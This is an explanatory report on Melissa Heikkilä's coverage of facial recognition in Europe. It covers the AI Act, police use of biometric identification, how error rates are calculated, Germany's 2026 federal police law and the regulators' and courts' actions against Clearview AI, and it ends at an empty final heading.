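# Melissa Heikkilä's reporting on facial recognition and biometric surveillance in Europe

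## Heikkilä's coverage and the law behind it

Melissa Heikkilä is a journalist who has covered artificial intelligence for POLITICO Europe, MIT Technology Review and the Financial Times. Some of her reporting covers facial recognition, software that compares the measured features of one face with those of others to find a likely match. European police forces use it to look for suspects and missing people. Clearview AI, an American company, built a search engine for faces from pictures on the web and came into conflict with Europe's privacy regulators. Between 2021 and 2024, European Union institutions argued over how much of this to ban in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

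### Career and published work

Heikkilä studied communication and media at the University of Helsinki, and worked for the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat and the broadcaster Yle. In October 2017 she joined The Economist, where she became an assistant news editor. POLITICO Europe then hired her to cover technology, the trade site Talking Biz News reported, and her early subjects included digital tax, the gig economy and consumer policy. Talking Biz News later reported that she had moved to artificial intelligence and taken over the weekly newsletter AI: Decoded, working from London with regular trips to Brussels. She joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022. Her staff biography there, *Melissa Heikkilä*, describes her subject as AI "and how it is changing our society". She joined the Financial Times as AI correspondent on 27 January 2025, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkila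 as AI correspondent*.

Four pieces on biometrics, or on the law that governs it, are demonstrably hers.

| Date | Outlet | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | POLITICO Europe | News report | A leaked draft of the AI Act |
| May 2022 | MIT Technology Review | News report | Clearview AI and its regulators |
| December 2023 | MIT Technology Review | Explainer | The political deal on the AI Act |
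| March 2024 | MIT Technology Review | Newsletter | What the finished AI Act will change |

The following account of her work is based on these four. POLITICO published more on the subject in 2021, including stories on the growing support for a ban among members of the European Parliament (MEPs). IAPP's *Bloc of EU lawmakers throws support behind total facial recognition ban*, a digest for privacy professionals, and Slashdot's *European Parliament Calls For a Ban On Facial Recognition* relay those stories but credit only POLITICO, without naming a reporter. Heikkilä may have written some of them, but this report attributes them to POLITICO.

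### The leaked draft of 2021

In her newsletter of March 2024, Heikkilä wrote that she had been the first reporter to obtain an early draft of the AI Act, in 2021. Coverage from the time supports most of this. The Next Web's *EU commission to take hard-line stance against 'high-risk' AI* (2021), dated 13 April, credits the leak to her by name. *EU plans ban on AI tech for mass surveillance, social credit scores*, a news agency story in Business Standard, credits POLITICO with reporting the draft first but does not name her. Heikkilä's POLITICO story, *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (2021), survives in an extract, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, dated 14 April. The Next Web's article indicates that the news must have been out by 13 April, about a week before the official text.

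Heikkilä's claim to have been first with the story is well supported, but the stronger claim, that no other reporter had held any draft before her, rests on her word. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups that campaigned for a ban, kept a running list of documents called *Facial Recognition & Biometric Mass Surveillance*. It includes two leaked drafts of the AI Act, one from January 2021 and one from 13 April, and does not identify who obtained either. January may be the date of the document rather than of the leak.

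The draft mattered because it was still changing. The law firm Allen & Overy noted in *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021) that the version of 21 April differed substantially from the one leaked the week before. The leaked text required prior authorisation for remote biometric identification, according to *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021), a note by the American privacy group EPIC. The official proposal went further and prohibited one form of the practice, with exceptions for the police. Understanding which form lawmakers singled out, and why, requires two distinctions that run through all the coverage.

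### Verification and identification

Facial recognition software computes a face template from each image, a list of numbers that describes the face, and measures how similar two templates are. If the similarity passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. At a passport gate, for example, a traveller presents a document, the gate photographs the traveller, and the software makes a single comparison between the new template and the one from the document. Identification is used to find out who someone is. The software compares one template with every template in a database, which may hold a few hundred faces or many millions, and returns the closest candidates.

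In *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, a study commissioned by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues (2021) distinguish verification from identification by the role of the person in front of the camera. Verification is a "cooperative" search, in which people know their image is being captured and agree to it, while identification is "non-cooperative" and may happen without consent. The researchers conclude that authentication systems do not at present create a risk of mass surveillance, but they caution that many of these systems rely on databases of millions of people, which a change in the law could open to other uses.

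Numbers separate the two operations as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. At a passport gate, a random stranger with someone else's passport would then get through about once in a million attempts. Now take a photograph of one person who is in no database and search it against a million templates. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

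1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or nearly two in three. A camera in a square multiplies the comparisons again. With 10,000 passers-by and 1,000 faces on the list the software makes ten million comparisons, and about ten innocent people set off an alert. Operators can raise the threshold to bring that down, but then the software misses more of the people they are looking for. An accuracy figure from a passport gate therefore reveals little about how the same software will perform in a crowd.

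In the AI Act, "remote biometric identification" means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Gait can also be used, although Ragazzi and colleagues found in 2021 that such alternatives to the face were marginal. The word "remote" has caused problems, and EDRi published a guide, *Remote biometric identification*, in January 2023 largely because people kept confusing the practice with other biometric systems.

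### Real-time and retrospective identification

In real-time identification, or live facial recognition, software compares faces from a video feed with a watchlist of wanted or missing people while the people filmed are still in view, so an officer can stop someone within moments. In retrospective identification, which the AI Act calls "post" identification, an investigator runs a stored image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera or a picture from a phone, against a database hours or years after the event. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that operators cannot avoid the stricter rules by holding footage back for a few minutes.

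Lawmakers have treated live facial recognition as more serious than retrospective searches. A live camera computes a template for everyone who walks past, nearly all of them unconnected to any investigation, and police have little time to check a match before acting. A retrospective search usually starts with a particular crime and face, and an investigator has time to check the result against other evidence.

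Critics answer that stored images are no less intrusive. Footage accumulates, so a later search can reach back over months and show who attended a protest or visited a clinic, even if no one suspected them at the time. A polemical article in Euronews (2023) argued along these lines and warned racialised communities of a "perpetual virtual line-up". Its cases concern mistakes as much as surveillance. Police in Louisiana used facial recognition and mistook Randall Reid for a robbery suspect, and he was jailed although he had never been to the state. In the Netherlands, where football clubs have scanned for banned fans, one supporter was fined over a match he had not attended. Two anecdotes, one of them American, don't establish how often this happens, but they do show that extra time for checking helps only if somebody uses it.

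### Data protection law

Two EU laws covered these practices before the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since May 2018, governs companies, schools, football clubs and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive, from the same period, governs police forces and prosecutors when they handle data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A regulation applies directly in every member state, but each national parliament must write a directive's requirements into its own law, so the rules for police differ more from country to country.

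Under the GDPR, an ordinary photograph of a face is personal data, but it counts as biometric data only once someone processes it by technical means that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, such as computing a face template for that purpose. Article 9 prohibits this processing unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The last is relevant to anyone who collects faces from websites.

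Consent is a weak legal basis for facial recognition. Ragazzi and colleagues describe two French high schools, in Nice and Marseille, that planned to use the technology on their pupils. A court found the scheme unlawful because the schools had too much power over pupils for them to consent freely. By the same reasoning, consent can hardly justify a camera in a public street, where people can refuse only by staying away.

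The rules for police are worded differently. Article 10 of the directive allows them to process biometric data for identification only where this is "strictly necessary" and where safeguards protect the people concerned. EU or national law must also authorise the processing, unless its purpose is to protect someone's vital interests or the person has manifestly made the data public. Whether the processing is lawful therefore depends on what counts as strictly necessary and how specific the authorising law has to be. Ragazzi and colleagues stress that courts and regulators must interpret both laws in light of the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

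National data protection authorities enforce these rules. Under the GDPR, they can demand information, issue warnings or reprimands, order an organisation to delete data, and ban the processing. They can also fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its authority may fine public bodies. The police directive sets no common scale of fines and leaves penalties to national law.

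The decisions in EDRi's list vary. Sweden's regulator imposed the country's first GDPR fine in August 2019, over facial recognition in a school. Two months later it said the police could use the technology to investigate crime. Denmark's regulator approved a use of automated facial recognition in 2019. In April 2021, Italy's regulator found that Sari Real Time, a live system for the police, did not comply with privacy law. The technology was the same in each case, but the outcome depended on who wanted to use it, for what purpose and under which national law.

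When a private company sells face searches to the police, both laws can apply. The GDPR covers the company that runs the database, and the national version of the directive covers the force that submits the photograph. Biometric Update's *Proposed facial recognition ban in EU doesn't go far enough* reported that Finland's data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Bureau of Investigation for using Clearview AI. That decision concerned the police's use of the service, not whether Clearview could lawfully hold the faces, which was a matter for other proceedings.

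### How the EU makes a law

Like almost all EU legislation, the AI Act began with the European Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that can formally propose a law of this kind. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) outlines the next steps. The proposal goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Each works out its own amendments, and both must agree on one text before it becomes law. Negotiators for the three institutions do much of the bargaining in closed meetings known as trilogues.

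The AI Act took three years, from the Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021 to formal adoption in 2024. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament voted on its own version in June 2023. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* explained at the time that the trilogues were the next step. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Heikkilä wrote an explainer about the deal, and American Libraries, a library magazine, excerpted its opening under her name.

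The procedure makes some headlines easy to misread. In October 2021, POLITICO reported that Parliament had called for a ban on police facial recognition in public places, but the vote was on a non-binding resolution. It showed the other institutions where a majority of MEPs stood but did not change the rules for any police force. Parliament's June 2023 vote mattered more because it set Parliament's negotiating mandate for the trilogues, but it did not change the law either.

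The AI Act did not replace the older rules either. Ragazzi and colleagues describe the proposal as a complement to the GDPR and the police directive. The directive generally requires a law that authorises the police to use biometric identification, and in many countries no law clearly did so. Campaigners worried that a ban with exceptions might provide that authorisation, since a list of permitted uses can be read as approving them. EDRi made this objection to the Council's text of December 2022, which it called a possible first step towards a legal basis for practices that existing EU law already ruled out. The Commission's defenders could reply that existing law had not stopped police forces from trying the technology, and that explicit limits would bind them more tightly than the disputed phrase "strictly necessary".

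## How European police use facial recognition

### The steps of a search

Live and retrospective searches follow much the same steps. A camera or an investigator supplies an image. Software finds the face in it, computes a template and compares it with those in a watchlist or photo database. An officer then looks at the result and decides what to do. An error at one step carries over into the next.

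Many of the difficulties with facial recognition come from the image. A 2021 study by Ragazzi and colleagues for the Greens/EFA group distinguishes controlled images, such as mugshots or passport photographs taken in good light, from uncontrolled ones, such as frames from a security camera. Facial recognition generally needs at least 300 pixels per metre of the scene. Cameras usually hang above head height and capture faces at an angle, and some people look down on purpose. Poor light, sunglasses, masks or other people in a crowd can also hide part of a face. Some systems accept a printed photograph as a real face because they don't check for a living person.

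The next step is face detection, the function that draws a rectangle around faces on a phone screen. It establishes only that a face is present and where it is. If the software misses a face, that person is left out of the search without anyone knowing.

Two photographs of the same person produce different templates because age, pose and light change the measurements, and two people who look alike can have similar templates. The researchers therefore overstate the template's precision when they describe it as unique to each individual.

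The results also depend on who is in the database. A search cannot find a suspect whose picture is missing, but it may still return the strangers who look most like them. A search of Germany's police database, INPOL, returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. A live system usually raises an alert only when a score passes the operator's threshold, so the operator faces the trade-off between false alerts and missed suspects described earlier.

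Specialists at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office inspect INPOL's candidates by eye and assess how probable the identification is. A court can use their assessment as evidence. Officers beside a live camera have far less time to check a match. The software picks out people who resemble the wanted person, so the mistakes that reach officers are the hardest to spot. Even a correct match can lead to a wrongful stop, for instance if the watchlist still includes someone whose warrant a court has withdrawn.

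### What an error rate measures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people walk past a live camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. One person could describe this operation as having a 0.1% false alert rate, while another could say that about 100 of its 109 alerts were wrong.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
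|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| No alert | 1 | about 99,890 | about 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The operator can truthfully say that the system finds 90% of wanted people and wrongly flags one innocent passer-by in a thousand, even though a critic is also right that about 92% of the alerts (100 of 109) are wrong. The two error rates differ because the operator divides the false alerts by the number of innocent passers-by, while the critic divides them by the total number of alerts.

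The critic's figure depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If 100 walked past instead of ten, the same software would produce about 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so nearly half the alerts would be right. Human checks can also reduce the number of innocent people stopped. If officers in the original example dismissed nine in ten false alerts and none of the correct ones, they would stop about ten innocent people and nine wanted people.

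Different denominators may explain a long-running British dispute, in which campaigners have said that 87% of identifications were wrong and police have put errors at between 0 and 0.08%. If the police figure is a share of everyone scanned, an error rate of 0.08% would mean 80 false alerts among 100,000 passers-by. If those 80 were 87% of all alerts, there would be about 92 alerts, about 12 of them correct, so both percentages could describe the same operation. The police figure of zero must come from a different deployment, because with no false alerts none of the identifications would be wrong. The difference in denominators settles the dispute only if both sides counted the same force's deployments over the same period.

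Both rates matter to someone deciding whether to allow a deployment. The share of passers-by wrongly flagged indicates how likely an innocent person is to be affected, and the share of alerts that are wrong indicates how much an officer should trust the next alert. Neither rate shows how many wanted people the system missed. To measure that, testers have to send people whose identities they know past the camera and count how many the system recognises.

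### Police systems in 2021

When Heikkilä obtained the draft AI Act in 2021, European police routinely used retrospective facial recognition searches but used live ones mostly in trials. The Greens/EFA study listed 11 of the 27 member states where police searched biometric databases by face: Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Slovenia. It gives the number of countries expected to follow as seven but names eight, and it includes Portugal both in that group and among the nine countries with no such plans. The totals are therefore approximate, but retrospective searching was clearly established in a large minority of member states and spreading.

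France's criminal records system, TAJ, covered 21 million people, and Italy's AFIS covered 9 million. German police had used facial recognition with their INPOL database since 2008. The study puts INPOL at 6.2 million people in one passage and at 5.8 million images of about 3.6 million people, as of March 2020, in another. Hungary's register held 30 million templates, about three times the country's population, because it drew on civil records such as identity documents. Finland, Latvia and the Netherlands also allowed searches of civil databases. Elsewhere police searched only criminal databases, but some of these included asylum seekers and visa applicants as well as suspects and convicts.

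Ragazzi and colleagues wrote that retrospective identification should not in principle amount to mass surveillance, because police search for a particular person once they have grounds for suspicion. Yet they recommended banning both retrospective and live identification in public spaces, arguing that investigators can pool images from many sources and do more harm. A worry about infrastructure connects the two positions, because once a state has made millions of photographs searchable by face, it needs only a change in the law and a connection to live cameras to identify people in the street.

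The researchers described live systems as still "experimental and localised". In 2017, Brussels airport acquired four cameras linked to facial recognition software for the airport police, without the knowledge of Belgium's supervisory body for police information. The head of the federal police compared the system to number plate recognition, which was legal. The supervisory body rejected the comparison and ruled that the deployment did not meet the conditions for lawful use.

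During the 2019 carnival in the Dutch city of 's-Hertogenbosch, a facial recognition system compared everyone entering the Korte Putstraat with pictures of people banned from the street. It singled out two people, who were refused entry. The researchers could not establish how many false alerts it had raised, so the two refusals do not show how accurate it was. They also do not show how many banned people got in.

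The most significant trial for later events took place in Berlin in 2017 and 2018, when Germany's federal police and the national railway company tested surveillance at Südkreuz station with 77 video cameras and a video management system. The authorities presented the project as a test of effectiveness. Ragazzi and colleagues objected that German authorities often justify departures from the usual rules by calling them tests, and that repeated pilots make surveillance seem normal whatever the results. Eight years later, the federal police gained permanent power to use live recognition at stations.

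In her four confirmed pieces, Heikkilä covered what the police would be allowed to do and what Clearview AI, whose service several European forces had tried, was selling. None of the pieces investigates a particular force or trial.

### Germany's law of 2026

The German government's bill to modernise the Federal Police Act, most of which dated from 1994, did not originally include live facial recognition. The interior committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, added it in July 2026. The committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), sets out the new power in section 31b. The power applies to the federal police, who are responsible for railway stations, airports and borders, but not to state police forces.

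The Bundestag voted for the bill on 10 July, but the vote turned out not to be final. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) had reported in its headline that parliament had approved live facial recognition. The law needed a majority of all members, or 316 out of 630, and members had voted by standing up, without an exact count. According to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, the investigative outlet Correctiv said that video showed fewer than 316 members in the chamber.

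Members voted again on 25 September and passed the bill by 322 votes to 134, with 118 abstentions, according to *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, a page on the parliamentary monitoring site abgeordnetenwatch. *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the states, also consented. The law took effect at the end of October, according to Amjahid's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026).

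Section 31b limits whose faces the police may look for:

- people responsible for an urgent danger to someone's life, or to the existence or security of the federation or a state
- people whom specific facts suggest will commit a terrorist offence in the foreseeable future
- particular victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- particular missing people who appear to be in urgent danger of death or serious harm to their health.

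A warrant for theft or fraud is therefore not enough to put someone on the watchlist. This makes the list much narrower than those used in retrospective searches, which also reduces false alerts. In the earlier illustration, a list of 1,000 faces produced about ten false alerts among 10,000 passers-by. A list of five faces would produce one false alert for every 20 crowds of that size. The system still scans everyone in the crowd, however, and any alert is false if none of the five people is there.

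A senior federal police official must get a court's approval for each operation. The order names the place, the end time, the software product and, where possible, the person sought. It lasts up to 72 hours. A court can extend it by up to 72 hours at a time for as long as the grounds persist, and section 31b sets no limit on the number of extensions. In an emergency, the official can issue the order without a court but must apply to one within 24 hours, and the order lapses if the court does not confirm it within that time.

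Two officers trained in the risks of AI must check every suggested match separately, although one is enough in an emergency. If they decide the match is wrong, the police may not store the data. The software may search only live images, and the police may not link the watchlist to other databases. These rules address the concern about infrastructure in the 2021 study, at least while parliament keeps them.

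The police must also record how many false positives each operation produces. The clause requiring this count does not mention the number of people scanned, which is needed to calculate the false alert rate that British police quote. The federal police themselves must also evaluate the power's effectiveness and its effect on fundamental rights, together with a scientific institution. The evaluation period begins two years after the first system goes into operation, so no findings can appear before late 2028.

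A separate proposal would extend retrospective searches to publicly accessible images online. Biometric Update reported in July that the Bundesrat wanted to change the code of criminal procedure so that police could search these images by face. Unlike a camera at a station, such a search could reach anyone whose picture is on the web.

### Benefits and objections

The German coalition's case for live facial recognition rests on its use in emergencies. In *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026), a press release from the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Fraktion), interior affairs spokesman Sebastian Fiedler argued that the technology could save lives in cases of terrorism, kidnapping, trafficking and missing people in mortal danger. This is plausible because officers cannot memorise many faces or watch every camera at a large station.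 But the release cites no case in which live recognition found such a person, and the benefit depends on police having a usable photograph and some idea of where to look.

Retrospective searches have a longer record. No investigator could look through INPOL's millions of photographs, so software that reduces them to a short list must save time when the right person is on it. The Greens/EFA study shows that police requests to the system have grown, which suggests that investigators find it useful. This growth is weaker evidence that the searches solve crimes, because the count includes requests that lead to an innocent lookalike or to no one, as well as those that identify a culprit.

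Most of the evidence on wrongful stops comes from individual cases, such as Randall Reid's, which don't show how often such stops happen. A police force could show this by publishing the number of people its officers stop after a false alert. That number should be smaller than the number of false alerts if officers' checks before a stop work.

The evidence on bias is more systematic, but much of what the researchers cite is American and dates from before 2021. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face analysis software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, with a gap of up to 34 percentage points. Classifying gender is a different task from matching a face to a watchlist. The American Civil Liberties Union tested matching the same year by using Amazon's software to compare photographs of members of Congress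 with mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of colour.

IBM and Microsoft changed their products after the 2018 findings, and a second audit found less bias, so the gap can be narrowed. The results show that a single average can hide large differences between groups, though they cannot predict how a system bought in 2026 will perform at a German station. A count of false positives also hides these differences if it does not record who was flagged.

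Retrospective searches cause most concern when police use them on protests. After the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, which drew large demonstrations, the city's police used software called Videmo 360 to search footage for suspects. Ragazzi and colleagues put the number of people in the resulting database at 100,000 and warned that such data can reveal who attended a gathering and their political or religious commitments. During live trials in London, some people who covered their faces to avoid the cameras were fined. Both cases give people a reason to stay away from demonstrations, but there is no measure of how many did, because police statistics don't record people who stay at home.

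Biometric Update reported that in the German debate, the Greens questioned whether live recognition was lawful and the Left warned that it would normalize excessive surveillance. The restrictions in section 31b address part of the legal objection. The Left's concern is about what later parliaments will add to the list of permitted searches, which a court reviewing individual 72-hour orders cannot control.

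## Clearview AI and Europe's data protection authorities

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells searches of a collection of photographs that it copied from the web. The collection is far larger than the police databases described above, which hold photographs from criminal records, identity documents and other official files. In May 2022, the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company and ordered it to delete its data on UK residents. Heikkilä covered the decision that month in "The walls are closing in on Clearview AI" for MIT Technology Review, and reported that regulators in different countries were starting to work together against the company.

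### How the search engine works

The most detailed public account of Clearview's system comes from the litigation over that fine. The company's top lawyer, Jack Mulcaire, gave evidence to a British tribunal in November 2022, and the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reproduces the resulting findings of fact.

Clearview first collects images by scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Its programs copy images from public pages, along with the page's address, any caption and, on social media, the profile's name and description. They do not bypass passwords or other privacy controls. Many websites also publish a file to ask automated visitors to stay away. Clearview's own general scraper follows that file where it bars search engines, but the company also takes images from outside contractors whose scrapers ignore it.

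Software then discards pictures without a face, computes a face template for each remaining face and stores similar templates close together to speed up searches. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system compares it with the stored templates and returns up to 120 images, with the most similar first, or none if nothing in the database is similar enough. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. The system does not estimate the probability that two pictures show the same person, and the officer decides whether they do.

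Each result links to the page where Clearview found the picture, which is the main difference from a mugshot search. In the examples shown to the tribunal, the results revealed people's friends, jobs and relationships, where they lived, and whether they smoked or drank. An officer can also set an alert for new matches as the scrapers find them.

The tribunal noted that Clearview had scored above 99% for accuracy in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That figure does not show how often an officer's search returns a lookalike, a risk that rises with the size of the database. Clearview's database held 3 billion images in March 2020, according to Fortune (2020). Two years later, Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images* put the total at more than 20 billion. It passed 40 billion in November 2023, and the same site's *Clearview facial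 recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* reported 50 billion in June 2024. By autumn 2026, the trade site's company profile, *Clearview AI*, gave a total of more than 70 billion.

These figures come from the company and count images, not people. Seventy billion images would average more than eight for every person alive, but some people appear in hundreds and others in none.

### The legal dispute

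Regulators object most to the templates. If these count as biometric data, Clearview may process them only under one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. European regulators have been unanimous that the templates are biometric data, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software.

Clearview replies that it uses only public images. The tribunal's findings support this account of the scraping, since the company's programs collect only what any visitor to a page could see. But the relevant exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and friends, employers and newspapers post many of the pictures of a person. Even people who post their own holiday photographs have not published a template of their face. The campaign group Privacy International argued in its complaint that the exception did not apply, and that Clearview had neither people's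 consent nor a "legitimate interest" that could justify collecting the data, according to the group's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

The company's other defence is that the GDPR does not apply to it. Mulcaire said in 2024 that Clearview had no place of business or customers in the EU, and did nothing else that would make it subject to the regulation. But the GDPR applies to a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or, under Article 3(2)(b), if its data processing relates to monitoring their behaviour there, so a company with no EU customers can still be covered. Most of the argument in court has been about what counts as monitoring.

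Clearview has also said it cannot comply. Hoan Ton-That, its chief executive at the time, argued that the company could not delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is a French citizen. The GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship, but it is no easier to tell from a photograph where someone lives.

After a legal settlement in May 2022, Clearview did try to filter out images from Illinois. It blocked photographs whose location data placed them in the state, and stopped computing templates from images on servers with Illinois addresses or on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their address. A similar filter for France would remove some images but miss many, since Clearview estimated that only 2% of its images carried location data. The company could also delete the data of people who identify themselves and ask.

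### Police trials and the first complaints

Regulators first had to deal with European police officers who had tried Clearview AI. In June 2020 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities coordinate their work, replied by letter to MEPs' questions about the service. The EDPB (2020) concluded that police use of such a service would "likely not be consistent with the EU data protection regime". It doubted that any EU or national law provided a legal basis. It also noted that an officer who uploads a picture sends personal data to a private company outside the EU, which the police directive allows only under strict conditions. The letter was an opinion, and the board expressly left open the possibility of national investigations.

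Two of those investigations ended in findings against the police. Sweden's regulator, IMY, found that a few police employees had used Clearview without authorisation and that the force had failed to ensure it handled the data lawfully. In Finland, a National Bureau of Investigation unit that works against child sexual abuse tested the service in early 2020 to identify possible victims. The bureau's management discovered this only in April 2021 (Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI reported to Data Protection Ombudsman*), and the National Police Board reported it to the regulator the next day. The deputy ombudsman later reprimanded the board (EDPB, *Finnish SA*) for processing biometric data illegally.

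The Finnish case is the hardest for Clearview's critics because the officers were trying to find abused children and had a growing amount of material to examine. Finnish law lets the police process facial images when a statutory duty makes it necessary, but the regulator objected to how this unit had done it. A good purpose did not excuse the police from checking whether they could lawfully send images of victims' faces to an American company.

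Clearview said in May 2021 that it had "never had any contracts with any EU customer" and was not available to customers in the EU, Fortune (2021) reported. That may be literally true if the Swedish and Finnish officers used free trials. In the UK, which was leaving the EU at the time, clients on trial accounts ran 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020.

In April 2021 BuzzFeed News found that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 American public bodies had used Clearview, often without their superiors' knowledge (IAPP, *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI*, 2021). A few days later POLITICO reported that such practices could hamper cooperation between the EU and the United States on artificial intelligence. IAPP's summary of the story (2021), which does not name the reporter, quotes the German Green MEP Alexandra Geese as saying that the illegal use of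 personal data for facial recognition "poses an issue for transatlantic cooperation on AI". The story came out just before the Commission proposed the AI Act, whose final version bans untargeted scraping of images to build face databases.

On 27 May 2021, privacy groups filed coordinated complaints in five countries. Privacy International complained in the UK and France, the Hermes Center in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece and noyb in Austria. They wanted the regulators to act together, since earlier cases in Hamburg and Sweden had been isolated.

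### Decisions against the company

All five authorities found that Clearview had broken the law, as did the Dutch regulator in a separate case later, but they differed over what to do about it.

| Date | Country | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | France | Order to stop processing and delete data within two months |
| February 2022 | Italy | €20 million fine and a deletion order |
| May 2022 | UK | £7,552,800 fine (about €9 million) and a deletion order |
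| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million fine and a deletion order |
| October 2022 | France | €20 million fine for ignoring the order of 2021 |
| May 2023 | France | Further €5.2 million penalty for the same reason |
| May 2023 | Austria | Order to erase the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, with no fine |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million fine and four enforcement orders |

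The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. The Dutch orders effectively required Clearview to stop its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress (2024). The Austrian regulator, however, imposed no general ban. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) describes an order covering one person's data.

Only the first three decisions in the table had been issued when Heikkilä's article appeared, so she anticipated most of the fines in her headline. Panichi and Swift had reached a similar view in *Clearview AI's global regulatory woes suggest a future of siloed privacy regimes* (March 2022). They noted that Australia and Canada had already forced the company to close its local operations, and thought it unlikely to return to many of the countries that had acted against it.

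The UK decision supported Heikkilä's point about cooperation, because it followed a joint investigation with Australia's privacy regulator. IAPP's *ICO lowers Clearview AI fine to 7.55M GBP* reported that the final fine was less than half the £17 million the ICO had proposed in November 2021. Ton-That complained of "misrepresentation" of the technology.

When a company has its main office in an EU member state, the GDPR makes that country's regulator responsible for leading cross-border cases. Clearview has no such office, so each authority could act only for its own territory. The authorities exchanged information and reached similar conclusions, but they issued separate decisions, and each had to work out how to enforce its own.

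### The British case

The UK is the only country in Europe where Clearview has challenged a fine in court. More than four years later, the judges have still not considered whether the company broke data protection law, because they have first had to decide whether the law applies to it.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, cancelled Clearview's fine. Clearview's remaining clients were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal held that work for them fell outside the scope of the GDPR. The judges still accepted much of the ICO's case. They found that police clients monitor people's behaviour when they use search results to work out where a suspect was or what the suspect was doing, and that Clearview's processing was related to that monitoring. They did not think Clearview itself monitored anyone, because computing and sorting templates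 was an "automated, mathematical exercise" that revealed nothing about behaviour.

The Upper Tribunal overturned this decision on 6 October 2025. Clearview had argued that its work was so bound up with its clients' work that British regulation would interfere with how foreign states fight crime. This argument draws on the principle that courts in one country generally avoid judging the official acts of another. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* recounts that the judges found Clearview's activities no more "merged" with its clients' than those of any two parties who exchange electronic data. They read the GDPR's exclusion as covering only activities that EU member states had kept under their own control.

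They also took a wider view of monitoring, under which a company can monitor people by automatically collecting and sorting their data for later use, even if no human is watching. On this view, Clearview monitors people when it builds the database, before any officer runs a search. The company's sales material makes its position harder to defend. In a product description on the American police site Police1, the company promises that the platform can uncover "patterns of life, associations, relationships and hidden networks".

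The ICO won on three of its four grounds, according to its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Members of the barristers' chambers 11KBW represented both Clearview and the regulator, and the chambers expected "widespread interest" among data protection lawyers, according to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (2026).

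*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three grounds of the appeal, based on the written argument of Privacy International, a party on the regulator's side. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour itself, denies that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and says that services to foreign states are exempt in any case. According to Privacy International, the company must win the first point and at least one of the other two. If the court finds that Clearview does its own monitoring, the clients' status does not matter.

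*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also told the court an order to delete data could end its business. If the company cannot separate British faces from the rest, it might have to delete everything to comply. This would explain why it has spent years contesting a fine smaller than those it ignored elsewhere.

No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which must then decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine should stand. The outcome will not bind EU courts, although British judges are interpreting almost the same text.

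### Why the fines have gone unpaid

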